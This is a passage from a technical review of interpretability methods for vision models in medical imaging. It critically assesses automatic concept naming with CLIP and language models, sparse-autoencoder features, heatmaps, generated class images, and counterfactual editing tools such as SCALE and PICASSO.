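Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided hand labelling altogether by using a vision-language model called CLIP. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together. The tool needs a model to examine, a set of unlabelled probe images, and a list of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 commonest English words. The procedure has three steps:

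1. CLIP turns each probe image *i* into an embedding *Iᵢ* and each concept *j* into an embedding *Tⱼ*. Their product, *Pᵢⱼ* = *Iᵢ* · *Tⱼ*, goes into a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept. It is high when CLIP finds that the word suits the picture.
2. The same images go through the model under examination, and the tool records how active the unit is on each.
3. The tool compares the unit's activations with each column of the matrix and returns the concept that matches best.

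The comparison in the third step makes a large difference. Ordinary cosine similarity found the correct name for 10 per cent of test units, averaged over four sets of probe images, while the method that Oikarinen and Weng adopted found it for 77 per cent. Their method first turns each row of the matrix into probabilities over the list:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(*aPᵢⱼ*) ÷ [exp(*aPᵢ*₁) + exp(*aPᵢ*₂) + …]

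Here *a* is a constant. The method favours concepts with a high probability on all of the unit's 100 most active images, and penalises concepts that also suit many other units.

The probabilities for each image add up to 1 across the words on the list, so if the right word is missing, the unit gets a wrong label. For example, suppose a unit responds to dust lanes, and "dust lane" gets 0.80, "spiral arm" 0.15 and "bar" 0.05. If "dust lane" is not on the list, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The unit is then labelled "spiral arm", with apparently good support.

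Oikarinen and Weng measured how the list of candidate names affected results on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit's true name is its class. They scored how close in meaning the chosen name was to the true one. The score was 0.42 with 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names. With the class names and well-matched probe images, 95 per cent of the units got exactly the right name. The figure fell to 46 per cent when the probe images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds. The tool still correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed units with these images, because CLIP already associates dog breeds with their appearance.

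CLIP may not associate rarer things with their names. In *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) tested it on moongates, which are circular openings in garden walls. A small version of CLIP recognised none, and for one picture its top three answers were "triumphal arch", "stone wall" and "steel arch bridge". A larger version recognised 79 per cent. Both versions had "moongate" in their list of possible answers, so a longer list would not have helped the smaller one.

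Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their tool works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well. They write that it may need adapting for "tasks that require highly specific knowledge such as classifying astronomical images", and suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained on the field's own images.

### What language models add

A language model can also write the candidate names, which avoids the need for a fixed list. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this, called *Describe-and-Dissect*. A captioning model describes each of the images that most activate a unit, and GPT-3.5 summarises the captions into five candidate names. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the tool chooses a name mainly by how strongly each candidate's pictures activate the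 unit.

This method produces a new list for every unit, including phrases that a general list would not contain. For models of everyday photographs, people chose its descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest earlier tool. However, GPT-3.5 works only from the captions, so it cannot name a detail that the captioning model left out. For an unusual cell or a radar image, both the captioning model and the image generator would be working outside their training distribution.

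Language models can also describe what a rare thing looks like. Barbano and colleagues had one write a short description of a moongate, used CLIP to synthesise images that matched the description, and trained CLIP on those images. The small CLIP model's accuracy on moongates rose from 0 to 60 per cent, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.1 to 56.4 per cent. The method relies on CLIP already recognising the parts, such as a circle, cut stone and a wall. For medical images, the team wrote the descriptions by hand using a radiology reference site and took only some elements from ChatGPT.

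### Mammograms and chest X-rays

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* follows Oikarinen and Weng's suggestion. It replaces CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, which was trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and replaces the common words with a list of 763 concepts. Two radiologists helped compile the 369 mammography terms from reports, the standard reporting system for breast imaging, and their own suggestions. The other 394 are everyday words for things such as materials and colours.

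By the paper's measure, the mammography model had learned 298 of the concepts. Excluding near-duplicates, 54 of the concepts it had missed were mammography terms. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, so mammograms cannot show them. Radiologists helped compile this list, so an unchecked list from a language model could well contain more terms that the images cannot show.

The tool also seems to have matched the main word in some terms and ignored the qualifier. For one unit, all five of the best-matching terms contained the word "calcification", and the five most active images did show calcium deposits. A radiologist confirmed three of the terms. But identifying "stable calcification" requires two scans taken at different times, and "secretory calcification" did not appear in the images. Another unit responded to breast implants, and its terms included "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms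 do not show. The qualifier matters in breast imaging because some types of calcification are harmless and others suggest cancer.

In the main experiment, Mammo-CLIP was both the model being examined and the source of the labels. If it cannot recognise a concept, that concept will be missing from the results, even if some unit responds to it in a way that Mammo-CLIP's text encoder cannot express. The general model used for comparison also supplied its own labels, with an image encoder trained on ImageNet and a text encoder trained on biomedical writing. It produced labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" for mammograms, which may reflect a poor labeller more than a poor model.

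Most studies of chest X-rays have named features without a list of concept names. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) say in *MedSAE* that a robust medical vocabulary is difficult to construct. They trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, and had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, name each feature from the images that activated it most. To test each name, they gave it to MedGemma with an equal mix of images that did and did not activate the feature, and asked the model to pick out the ones that did.

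Twenty-one distinct names for the dictionary's features passed 70 per cent accuracy, compared with two for the numbers in the original embedding. Part of that gap arises because the dictionary had 8,192 features to name and the embedding had only 512 numbers. But Renzulli and colleagues also report that a larger share of the features than of the numbers reached high accuracy. The best name, at 82 per cent, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". A checker could reach that accuracy by recognising the oedema alone, so the score gives little support to the other two findings. Many of the 21 names are variations on fluid in or around the lungs.

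Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, used such names to write radiology reports. They labelled the features of a chest X-ray encoder with the help of the reports that accompany the images, then wrote each new report by joining the descriptions of the active features. On a score based on 14 common findings, the new reports did up to 52 per cent better than those of CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans, and reached about 90 per cent of the score of MAIRA-2, the leading system at the time. This score would have been lower if the names for common findings were badly wrong, but it hardly tests the names for rare ones.

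#### Naming from reports alone

MAIRA-2 is a language model that takes in chest X-rays and writes the findings section of a report. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on one of MAIRA-2's middle layers and tried to name nearly all of them, whereas most studies report only a selection.

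To name each feature, the team gave GPT-4o 50 text examples without the X-rays, because earlier work had cast doubt on how well GPT-4 models understand X-rays. A language model then used each name to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new examples. The predictions were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were correct) with recall (the share of actual activations that were predicted). Only 288 features, or 1.8 per cent, scored above 0.75, while 46 per cent scored below 0.5, the score random guessing would give.

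Even an F1 of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because answering "active" every time on a balanced set gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so many of the names were too general. Low-scoring features often had names like "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which would fit a large share of radiology reports.

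The high-scoring names included chest tube placement (0.96), a winding or calcified aorta (0.89) and use of the word "however" (0.93). All of these can be identified from the text of a report. If a feature responded to something in the X-ray that radiologists leave out of their reports, GPT-4o had no evidence for naming it. The 46 per cent may therefore include features that are meaningful but visible only in the X-rays.

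A good score also did not mean that a feature could control the model's output. The team added a feature's direction to the model's internal embeddings while the model wrote a report, and a language model judged the changes. Even for the best feature, only 11.3 per cent of reports changed in the intended way without other changes. A feature named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" had an F1 of 0.86, but strengthening it in one report added mentions of a collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion, and did not add a mention of a telephone call.

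### Words for whole tissue slides

Pathology has more text to draw on. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* describes SCOPE, a method for explaining models that classify an entire slide, for example by tumour type. SCOPE uses a list of 989 terms mined from the captions of educational pathology videos. A language model filtered the list to remove diagnoses such as "carcinoma", so that explanations could not contain the answer. Other steps merged near-duplicates and dropped rare terms.

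The classifier averages the embeddings of a slide's tiles, giving more weight to the tiles that matter for the task, and computes a score as the dot product of this average and a list of weights *w*. SCOPE rewrites the average as a sum of about 25 concept directions, *u*₁*c*₁ + *u*₂*c*₂ + …, plus a remainder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the directions are the text embeddings of the 989 terms, so each one already has a name. Concept *k* contributes *uₖ*(*cₖ* · *w*) to the score. A language model then turns the average contributions for a class into one to three sentences.

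To test the sentences, the team chose 11 tumour classes whose appearance is well known and had a pathologist approve a reference description of each. A language model then scored how well the sentences matched these descriptions, using F1. On 47 explanations, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with a pathologist's.

| How the concepts were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity to each tile, using the whole list | 0.11 |
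| The 25 most similar to each tile | 0.31 |
| Sparse sum for each tile | 0.47 |
| SCOPE: sparse sum for the whole slide | 0.50 |

Plain similarity, which CLIP-Dissect's matrix also relies on, did no better than chance here. With 989 related terms, many that have nothing to do with a tile still score highly for it. A sparse sum removes most of these spurious terms because it fits the terms to the embedding jointly and keeps only a few.

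The choice of vision-language model mattered almost as much. SCOPE's usual model, PathGen-CLIP, scored 0.50, while two other pathology models scored 0.27 and 0.22, although all three classified the slides well. Evidently, a model can separate tumour types without placing the words for their features in the right part of the embedding space. Even PathGen-CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", which are different things.

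A list of 3,346 terms worked no better than one of 989. Adding the specific terms missing for each class raised the average F1 by 5 points, and the F1 for liver cell cancer by 22. The team knew which terms to add because it already had the reference descriptions, so nobody could do the same for a tumour whose appearance is unknown.

The team also ran SCOPE on 26 molecular properties whose visible signs are largely unknown. For head and neck tumours caused by HPV, the explanation included dark-staining cells and dense immune cells, which agrees with earlier studies. It also contained the claim that the pattern was consistent with basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Since the filter had removed diagnoses from the list, this diagnosis probably came from the language model that wrote the summary.

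### CT and MRI without captions

Whole-body scans seldom come with text about each image, so Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma both to name features and to check the names. They used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans to compare DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, with BiomedParse, a biomedical one. As an untrained baseline, they included a model with BiomedParse's structure but random weights. They trained 32 Matryoshka sparse autoencoders with different settings for each model, then selected one for DINOv3 and one for BiomedParse, each with 8,192 features.

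The researchers ranked the features by how consistently the ten top-activating images showed the same organs, and by how few organs those images contained. For each of the top 100 features in each model, MedGemma wrote a description from five varied images and their metadata (scan type, orientation, anatomy shown and patient demographics). In a separate run, MedGemma saw the same five images with five descriptions, including the feature's own, and ranked the descriptions by fit. It put the correct description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance.

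These results are well above chance, but the task was much easier than naming an arbitrary feature:

- The 100 features are about 1 per cent of the dictionary, and the ranking selected those with the clearest link to an organ.
- The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen other features. If the images show a pelvis on CT and the alternatives mention brains, knees and MRI, recognising the body part is enough.
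- The metadata told MedGemma the scan type and anatomy when it wrote the name, and the images confirmed them when it checked. A name that merely repeated the metadata could pass.
- MedGemma checked each name on the images from which it had written the name. A description could fit those five and fail on the feature's other images.

The random-weight model would have been a useful control, but Wesp and colleagues left it out of the naming test because they judged that its features lacked meaningful structure. Their other measurements only partly support this. Embeddings from the random model identified anatomy with an AUROC of at most 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the trained models. On the organ-consistency score, the random model ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 across settings and DINOv3 from 0.36 to 0.71. BiomedParse ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, which overlaps with the random model. Even an untrained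 network can give similar outputs for similar-looking images, such as slices through the same organ. MedGemma might therefore have named some of the random model's features successfully, which would make the result of 70 out of 100 less impressive.

The dataset also excludes scans with disease, so the names cover scan types, viewing planes, anatomy and demographics. The test does not show whether MedGemma could name a feature for a tumour or a bleed. No clinician checked the names. Wesp and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect and call expert evaluation a key next step.

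### Testing names on new images

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They had GPT-4.1 name features from sparse autoencoders trained on embeddings of tissue slides and satellite images, then use each name to classify up to 200 new images as active or inactive for that feature. The average F1 was around 70 per cent for both kinds of image. Precision and recall were also both close to 70 per cent, so GPT-4.1 did not get this score by answering "active" every time.

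Meissen and colleagues also tested how best to choose the active images from which GPT-4.1 works out a name:

| Active images used for naming | F1, tissue slides | F1, satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| The most active of all | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Random, above the 90th percentile of activation | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Random, above the 50th percentile | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Random, above the 10th percentile | 68.8% | 70.8% |

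Choosing the most active images, the usual method, gave the worst results. The strongest activations are often outliers. For example, one feature for pale staining was most active on empty slides. Increasing the number of examples shown to GPT-4.1 from 1 to 24 also raised the score, from 64.3 to 68.1 per cent on tissue images and from 63.4 to 69.7 per cent on satellite images.

A low score on this test may mean that the name is wrong, that the feature mixes several concepts, or that GPT-4.1 can't recognise the concept even when the name is right. The team could separate these causes for a set of synthetic faces, because it knew the true attributes and had found a direction for each. GPT-4.1's names scored 85.2 per cent on the faces, and the true names scored 88.2 per cent. The tissue and satellite features had no true names for this comparison. GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, and newer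 ones may do better at both naming and checking.

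## What can heatmaps and generated images show?

Experts who see only a concept's name can't easily tell when the name is wrong. Pictures give a pathologist or radiologist something to compare directly with real tissue or scans. Heatmaps mark the regions of a real image that most influenced a model's output, and generated images show what the model responds to. Neither needs a concept vocabulary, although someone still has to interpret the result.

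### How a gradient heatmap works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017, and it became a standard way to make heatmaps for convolutional networks, an older type of vision model. The later layers of such a network consist of channels. Each channel is a small map of how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. To explain the score *y* for a class, Grad-CAM takes four steps:

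1. Calculate the gradient, which is how much *y* would rise if a channel became slightly more active at a given position.
2. Average each channel's gradients over all positions to get a single weight for that channel, α*ₖ*.
3. Multiply each channel's map *Aₖ* by its weight, add up the maps, and replace negative values with zero: heat = ReLU(α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + …).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and overlay it in colour.

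Because of the third step, a heatmap shows where a model responded but not which property it responded to. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs. One channel responds to the edge of the lung and has a weight of 0.6, while another responds to chest tubes and has a weight of 0.3. A position where the first channel has an activation of 1 gets a heat of 0.6, and so does a position where the second has an activation of 2, so the two look the same in the heatmap. But a chest tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on it would miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

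The problem is worse when the evidence is a texture. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pneumonia, which appears on an X-ray mainly as cloudiness in the lungs. A heatmap can mark the cloudy area without showing that the cloudiness is what matters. The evidence may also be everywhere in the image. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model finds no colon cancer on a tissue slide, a map of the supporting regions may highlight the whole slide.

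In the early 2020s, several teams found that even the locations heatmaps highlighted were often unreliable. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located findings significantly less well than a radiologist did. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

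Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight heatmap methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For collapsed lungs, the heatmaps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the condition scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a trained detector.

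A heatmap can score low even when it is right about the model. If a classifier relies on a chest tube, an accurate heatmap will highlight the tube and miss the lung. Arun and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones. A heatmap that stays much the same after this change can't be showing what the model learned. Five of the eight methods failed the test on the collapsed-lung data, and two failed it on the pneumonia data, because their heatmaps didn't change enough.

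In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations help people find shortcuts. They planted signals in images and trained models to rely on them. The explanations were of little use to people who didn't already know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also highlighted a planted signal when the model did not rely on it.

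### Images optimised to excite a class

Researchers can also generate an image that strongly activates a class or a feature. They keep the model's weights fixed, start from random noise, and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the activation. If they adjust the pixels directly, the image tends to fill with fine, meaningless patterns. A common remedy is to represent the image as a sum of waves and adjust the strength of each wave instead.

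Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether pathologists can read generated images. They added a simple classifier to UNI, a pathology foundation model, and trained it on 100,000 patches of colorectal tissue from 86 slides, labelled with nine classes such as fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumour. They then optimised images for each class over 8,192 steps and asked four pathologists to assign real patches and generated images to the nine classes.

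The pathologists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 on the real patches and 0.31 on the generated images. Some classes remained easy to recognise, such as fat, whose images showed large empty spaces with thin walls, and lymphocytes, whose images showed dense clusters of small dark nuclei. The pathologists had more trouble separating smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, because both are pink and contain spindle-shaped cells. They did worse on images for 11 types of cancer, and sometimes mistook breast cancer for kidney cancer.

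Gustav and colleagues argue that much of this ambiguity comes from the tissue itself. They found that the model's embeddings overlapped most for the cancers that pathologists also found hard to tell apart on real slides. That may explain the results for cancer types, but it can't fully explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, because both tests used the same nine tissue classes and the classifier separated them well. Either the generated images leave out some of what the classifier uses, or they show it in a form that people can't read.

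The same team had more success with activation atlases. To make one, they arranged the embeddings of real patches on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the embeddings in each cell. They then optimised an image for each cell so that its embedding *f*(image) came as close as possible to the average *f*\*:

minimise ‖*f*(image) − *f*\*‖²

For the nine tissue classes, the pathologists' agreement on these images was 0.58. One possible reason this is higher than 0.31 is that the target comes from real tissue, whereas maximising a class score can produce images unlike any real tissue. The atlases also worked well for a few broad groups of cancer (kappa 0.82), but poorly for the 11 cancer types (kappa 0.11).

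These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so the pathologists could all agree on a class and be wrong. An atlas image may also have more than one valid interpretation, because it represents an average of many patches. Gustav and colleagues tried replacing the pathologists with automatic measures of image similarity, but none was adequate.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image starts from a real image and changes it just enough to alter the model's output. A simple version of the objective is:

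*L*(*x*′) = −log *p*(target | *x*′) + λ*d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original image and *x*′ is the altered one. The first term gets smaller as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class. The second is the difference between the images, and λ sets how strongly to penalise it. If adding small red spots to an image of a healthy retina changes the classifier's label to "diseased", an ophthalmologist can see where the change is and what it looks like.

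For an ordinary classifier, minimising this loss over the pixels often produces a change too faint for a person to see. Researchers therefore add a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic images, and restrict *x*′ to images that it can make. The changes are then visible, but it is unclear whether they reflect the features the classifier uses or the kinds of images the generator tends to produce.

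#### When the generator ignores the classifier

Mertes and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a CycleGAN produces images that look like counterfactuals without ever using the classifier. A CycleGAN is a pair of generators that can learn from labelled images to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of pneumonia and back. Its training penalises any difference between an original image and the same image after it has been converted and converted back, which encourages the generators to leave everything else unchanged.

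As Mertes and colleagues note, such images would be counterfactuals for a classifier that never made mistakes. Even then, they might not be good explanations, because if pneumonia changes an X-ray in two ways and the classifier uses only one, the generator will still draw both. The team therefore added the classifier's decision to the generators' training objective. In a study with people who were not medical experts, participants understood the classifier better with these counterfactuals than with two heatmap methods. They also trusted the system more, though that is not evidence that the explanations were correct.

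Guiding the generator with the classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose diseased retinas usually have both red haemorrhages and yellow deposits, and the classifier responds only to the haemorrhages. The generator will add haemorrhages, but it may add yellow deposits too, because its training images rarely show one without the other. The classifier's output changes as intended, but the image doesn't show which change was responsible.

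#### Retinal images

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a diffusion model to generate counterfactuals for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the eye. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. They added noise to a real photograph up to the halfway point of a 1,000-step process and then had the model remove it. At each step of the removal, they used the classifier's gradient to nudge the image towards the target class, and also nudged it back towards the original photograph.

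The team also swapped the classifier while keeping the generator, which helps to separate their effects. When they used an ordinary classifier to make healthy eyes look diseased, hardly any visible lesions appeared. But when they used the same classifier to make diseased eyes look healthy, the lesions disappeared. The diffusion model seems to have done much of the removal on its own, so a lesion's disappearance is weak evidence that the classifier relied on it.

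Clear new lesions appeared only when the team used an adversarially robust classifier, which is trained to give stable answers despite small, deliberate changes to an image. The gradients of such classifiers correspond better to visible features, but this one had a balanced accuracy of only 74.4 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The final method used the robust classifier's gradient but limited how far its direction could differ from that of the ordinary classifier's gradient. The new lesions are therefore evidence about a mixture of the two classifiers, not just the more accurate one.

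The generated images were convincing. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at sets of two real photographs and one generated one, and picked out the generated one 36.3 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. The ophthalmologists were right 90.4 per cent of the time with images from an older method, which used classifier gradients without a generator and sometimes covered lesions with artificial blood vessels.

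In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eyes had retinopathy serious enough for referral. They were right for 81 per cent of the real photographs and 78 per cent of the counterfactuals. The test used only 20 images of each kind, and the team had chosen counterfactuals that most participants in the first test took for real. The confidence interval was wide enough to include a substantial difference in either direction.

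Ilanchezian and colleagues faced a trade-off in choosing the weight λ. When they kept the image close to the original, traces of the old lesions sometimes remained. When they loosened this constraint, the lesions disappeared but the blood vessels also changed. Someone comparing the two images might conclude that the classifier relies on the shape of the vessels.

A counterfactual's realism is weak evidence that it explains a classifier. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose image generators, from OpenAI and Google, to make chest X-rays of four conditions. Four radiologists recognised 45 per cent of these images as synthetic, and only 34 per cent when the generator had started from a real X-ray of a healthy person. No classifier was involved, so the images could not have explained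 one.

#### Changing one attribute at a time

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to change one visual attribute at a time. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained an image generator using the classifier's output, then searched the generator's internal settings for those that changed the classifier's prediction. Each setting controls a visual attribute, so an expert can watch that attribute alone become stronger or weaker.

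The team applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. A panel of experts from several fields interpreted the attributes. Some were known clinical signs, others were probably confounders, and a few were plausible associations that the panel had not seen described. StylEx cannot sort attributes into these groups, because the classifier's output may change just as much for a confounder as for a sign of disease. An attribute can also contain more than one visible change if the generator has learned to produce them together.

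In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactuals to audit five skin-lesion classifiers. For each classifier, they generated versions of a lesion that it rated as more benign or more malignant, and dermatologists described the differences. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance affects every pixel, so a classifier's reliance on it would be hard to show with a heatmap. With counterfactuals, a dermatologist can see the colour balance change and describe it in ordinary words.

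### Editing whole tissue slides

A tissue slide is far too large for a generator to redraw in one pass. SCALE, the system that Qin and colleagues developed, edits it in small tiles. The team first trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on 141.1 million tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides. To change a slide's predicted class, SCALE works as follows:

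1. It selects the tiles to which the slide classifier gives the most weight.
2. It selects a feature associated with the target class and moves the tile's features towards a prototype for it.
3. A diffusion model draws new tiles from the altered embeddings, in overlapping windows so that neighbouring tiles fit together.
4. The new tiles go back through the classifier, which makes a new prediction.

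Because of the last step, the classifier processes the same picture that the pathologist sees. The windows overlap because seams between tiles might affect the classifier's output. The overlap reduced the team's measure of breaks at the borders by about 80 per cent compared with drawing each window separately.

Qin and colleagues tested nine kinds of change on 134 slides. The probability of the target class generally rose as they edited more tiles, but the share of tiles they had to edit to change the classifier's result varied widely. Changing the result from normal colon tissue to tumour required editing about 6 per cent of the tiles. In prostate cancer, editing about 1 per cent was enough to change it from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5, the most severe. That may be reasonable if a small area of severe cancer should determine the result, but the classifier could also be too sensitive to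 something in the generated tiles.

For head and neck tumours, the classifier predicts whether the cancer is linked to the virus HPV. Editing half the tiles to look HPV-negative brought the probability of that class close to 1. The probability of "HPV-positive" reached only about 0.7, even after SCALE edited the whole slide to look positive. The feature that SCALE added may be only part of what the classifier uses to recognise HPV, or the generator may draw it poorly.

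The strength of each edit also affects what an image can show. In one kidney example, an edit at 40 per cent strength raised the predicted probability of tumour from 0.021 to 0.999. Increasing the edit to full strength almost tripled the activation of the chosen feature but hardly affected the prediction. The full-strength image therefore shows much more change than was needed to alter the prediction.

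Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two judging each case, without knowing how each image had been made. In 55 of 60 judgements, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those of two simpler methods. In 58 of 60, they said the edited image fitted the target class better than the original. These are good results, but the first comparison was with weaker methods, not with real tissue. In the second, the original belonged to a different class, so the edited image only had to change recognisably towards the target class.

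The review also cannot show that the classifier normally relies on the features SCALE adds. SCALE chooses features already associated with the target class, so pathologists would expect to recognise them. The classifier could respond to such a feature when SCALE adds it but still rely mainly on something else in real slides.

One of the simpler methods changed a single feature of the sparse autoencoder instead of moving all the features towards a prototype. Qin and colleagues found that this often caused unintended changes or visible flaws. This matters for PICASSO, which relies on changing individual features.

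### PICASSO

In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) combined a sparse autoencoder with an image generator to create PICASSO, which they describe as an atlas of visual concepts across cancers. They trained the autoencoder on embeddings of more than 120 million patches from TCGA slides, covering 32 types of cancer. The embeddings came from Virchow2, a pathology foundation model. With 30 active features per patch, the reconstructions explained more than 80 per cent of the variance and hardly changed the predictions of classifiers that used them.

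The atlas's concepts are the features that are active on more than 0.1 per cent of patches, about 10,000 of the 40,960 in its dictionary. Pathologists have not named all of them. SCALE's separate dictionary also produced features that match recognisable tissue patterns, which gives the general approach some independent support. However, both dictionaries used TCGA slides, so they could share that collection's peculiarities.

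#### Drawing a feature

Top-activating images are often hard to interpret in pathology because each patch contains many things. Kim and colleagues therefore built Emb2Img, a diffusion model that generates a tissue patch from an embedding. Its design follows the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, but it takes Virchow2 embeddings instead of text. To see what a feature meant, they raised its activation in steps, rebuilt the embedding at each step, and used Emb2Img to generate a patch from it. When they raised a feature for lymphocytes, the generated patches contained more lymphocytes.

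Emb2Img has the same ambiguity as other generators. As the activation of a feature associated with metastatic cancer rose, the generated images showed more tumour cells and more lymphocytes. The feature may represent the combination, or Emb2Img may have learned that the two usually appear together. In Kim and colleagues' audits, the classifier also receives the altered embedding, not the image that Emb2Img generates from it for the pathologist. SCALE runs the generated image back through the classifier, so the prediction is based on the image itself.

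Two board-certified pathologists interpreted the features. They first looked at the top-activating patches and described their shared pattern in standard terms. For subtler features, they also watched the generated series. Kim and colleagues report that the pathologists confirmed the concepts as recognisable and clinically meaningful. But the pathologists co-wrote the paper, which describes no blinded or scored test of their interpretations. This is weaker evidence than SCALE's blinded review, although that review tested edited images rather than feature names.

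#### Auditing a classifier and removing an artefact

Kim and colleagues used the atlas to audit a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They measured each feature's contribution with integrated gradients, which raises all the features together from zero to their actual values and tracks how much each adds to the score. The contributions sum to the total change in the score. Setting the five most important features to zero changed the prediction from tumour to normal in more than 80 per cent of 1,000 images. The most important feature corresponded to sheets of large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, which a pathologist would look for.

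Kim and colleagues also tried to remove a shortcut. Tissue sometimes folds when a technician places it on a slide, and a classifier can learn to use the folds. The team labelled 1,000 patches with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones, looked for features that separated them, and used Emb2Img to check whether changing each feature added or removed a fold. This left five features. Setting the two strongest to zero removed the folds from more than 80 per cent of 100 images, judging by what Emb2Img then generated.

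To test the effect on a classifier, they trained one on data in which folds appeared mostly with normal tissue. The classifier detected 99.0 per cent of tumours in similar data, but only 61.2 per cent in a test set where the folds appeared with tumours. Setting the fold features to zero raised this to 95.0 per cent without retraining.

This shows that the features accounted for most of the shortcut, but the conditions were favourable because the team had planted the shortcut, knew what it looked like, and could label examples. The result also covers only tumour samples. The classifier had learned to treat folds as a sign of normal tissue, so removing this shortcut should make it more likely to predict a tumour. The correction's overall usefulness therefore also depends on how often the classifier then mistakes normal tissue for a tumour.

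#### Simulating a treatment

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated a therapy that gives patients more of their own tumour-fighting lymphocytes. They increased the lymphocyte features in slides from 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model then predicted a lower risk. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻³¹, but its Mann-Whitney *U* of 3,827 would correspond to about 0.0005 for two groups of 76. With either p-value, the result shows only how the survival model responds to more lymphocytes, not whether the therapy would help these patients.

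#### Hobnail cells and EGFR mutations

Kim and colleagues' main biological finding concerns lung cancers with mutations in the EGFR gene, which certain drugs can treat. Models can predict these mutations from ordinary tissue slides, but it has been unclear which features of the tissue they use. For one such model, the two most important features showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the opening of a gland like the heads of nails. Across 530 patients, these features had correlations of 0.189 and 0.330 with the mutation. They therefore account for about 4 and 11 per cent of the variation in mutation status, so neither could replace a genetic test.

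Pathologists had already linked hobnailing to EGFR mutations when the paper described it as a previously unrecognised marker. *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* (2010), a review of earlier research, lists the hobnail cell type among three tissue features that are good predictors of these mutations. The association therefore has support from work that didn't use PICASSO.

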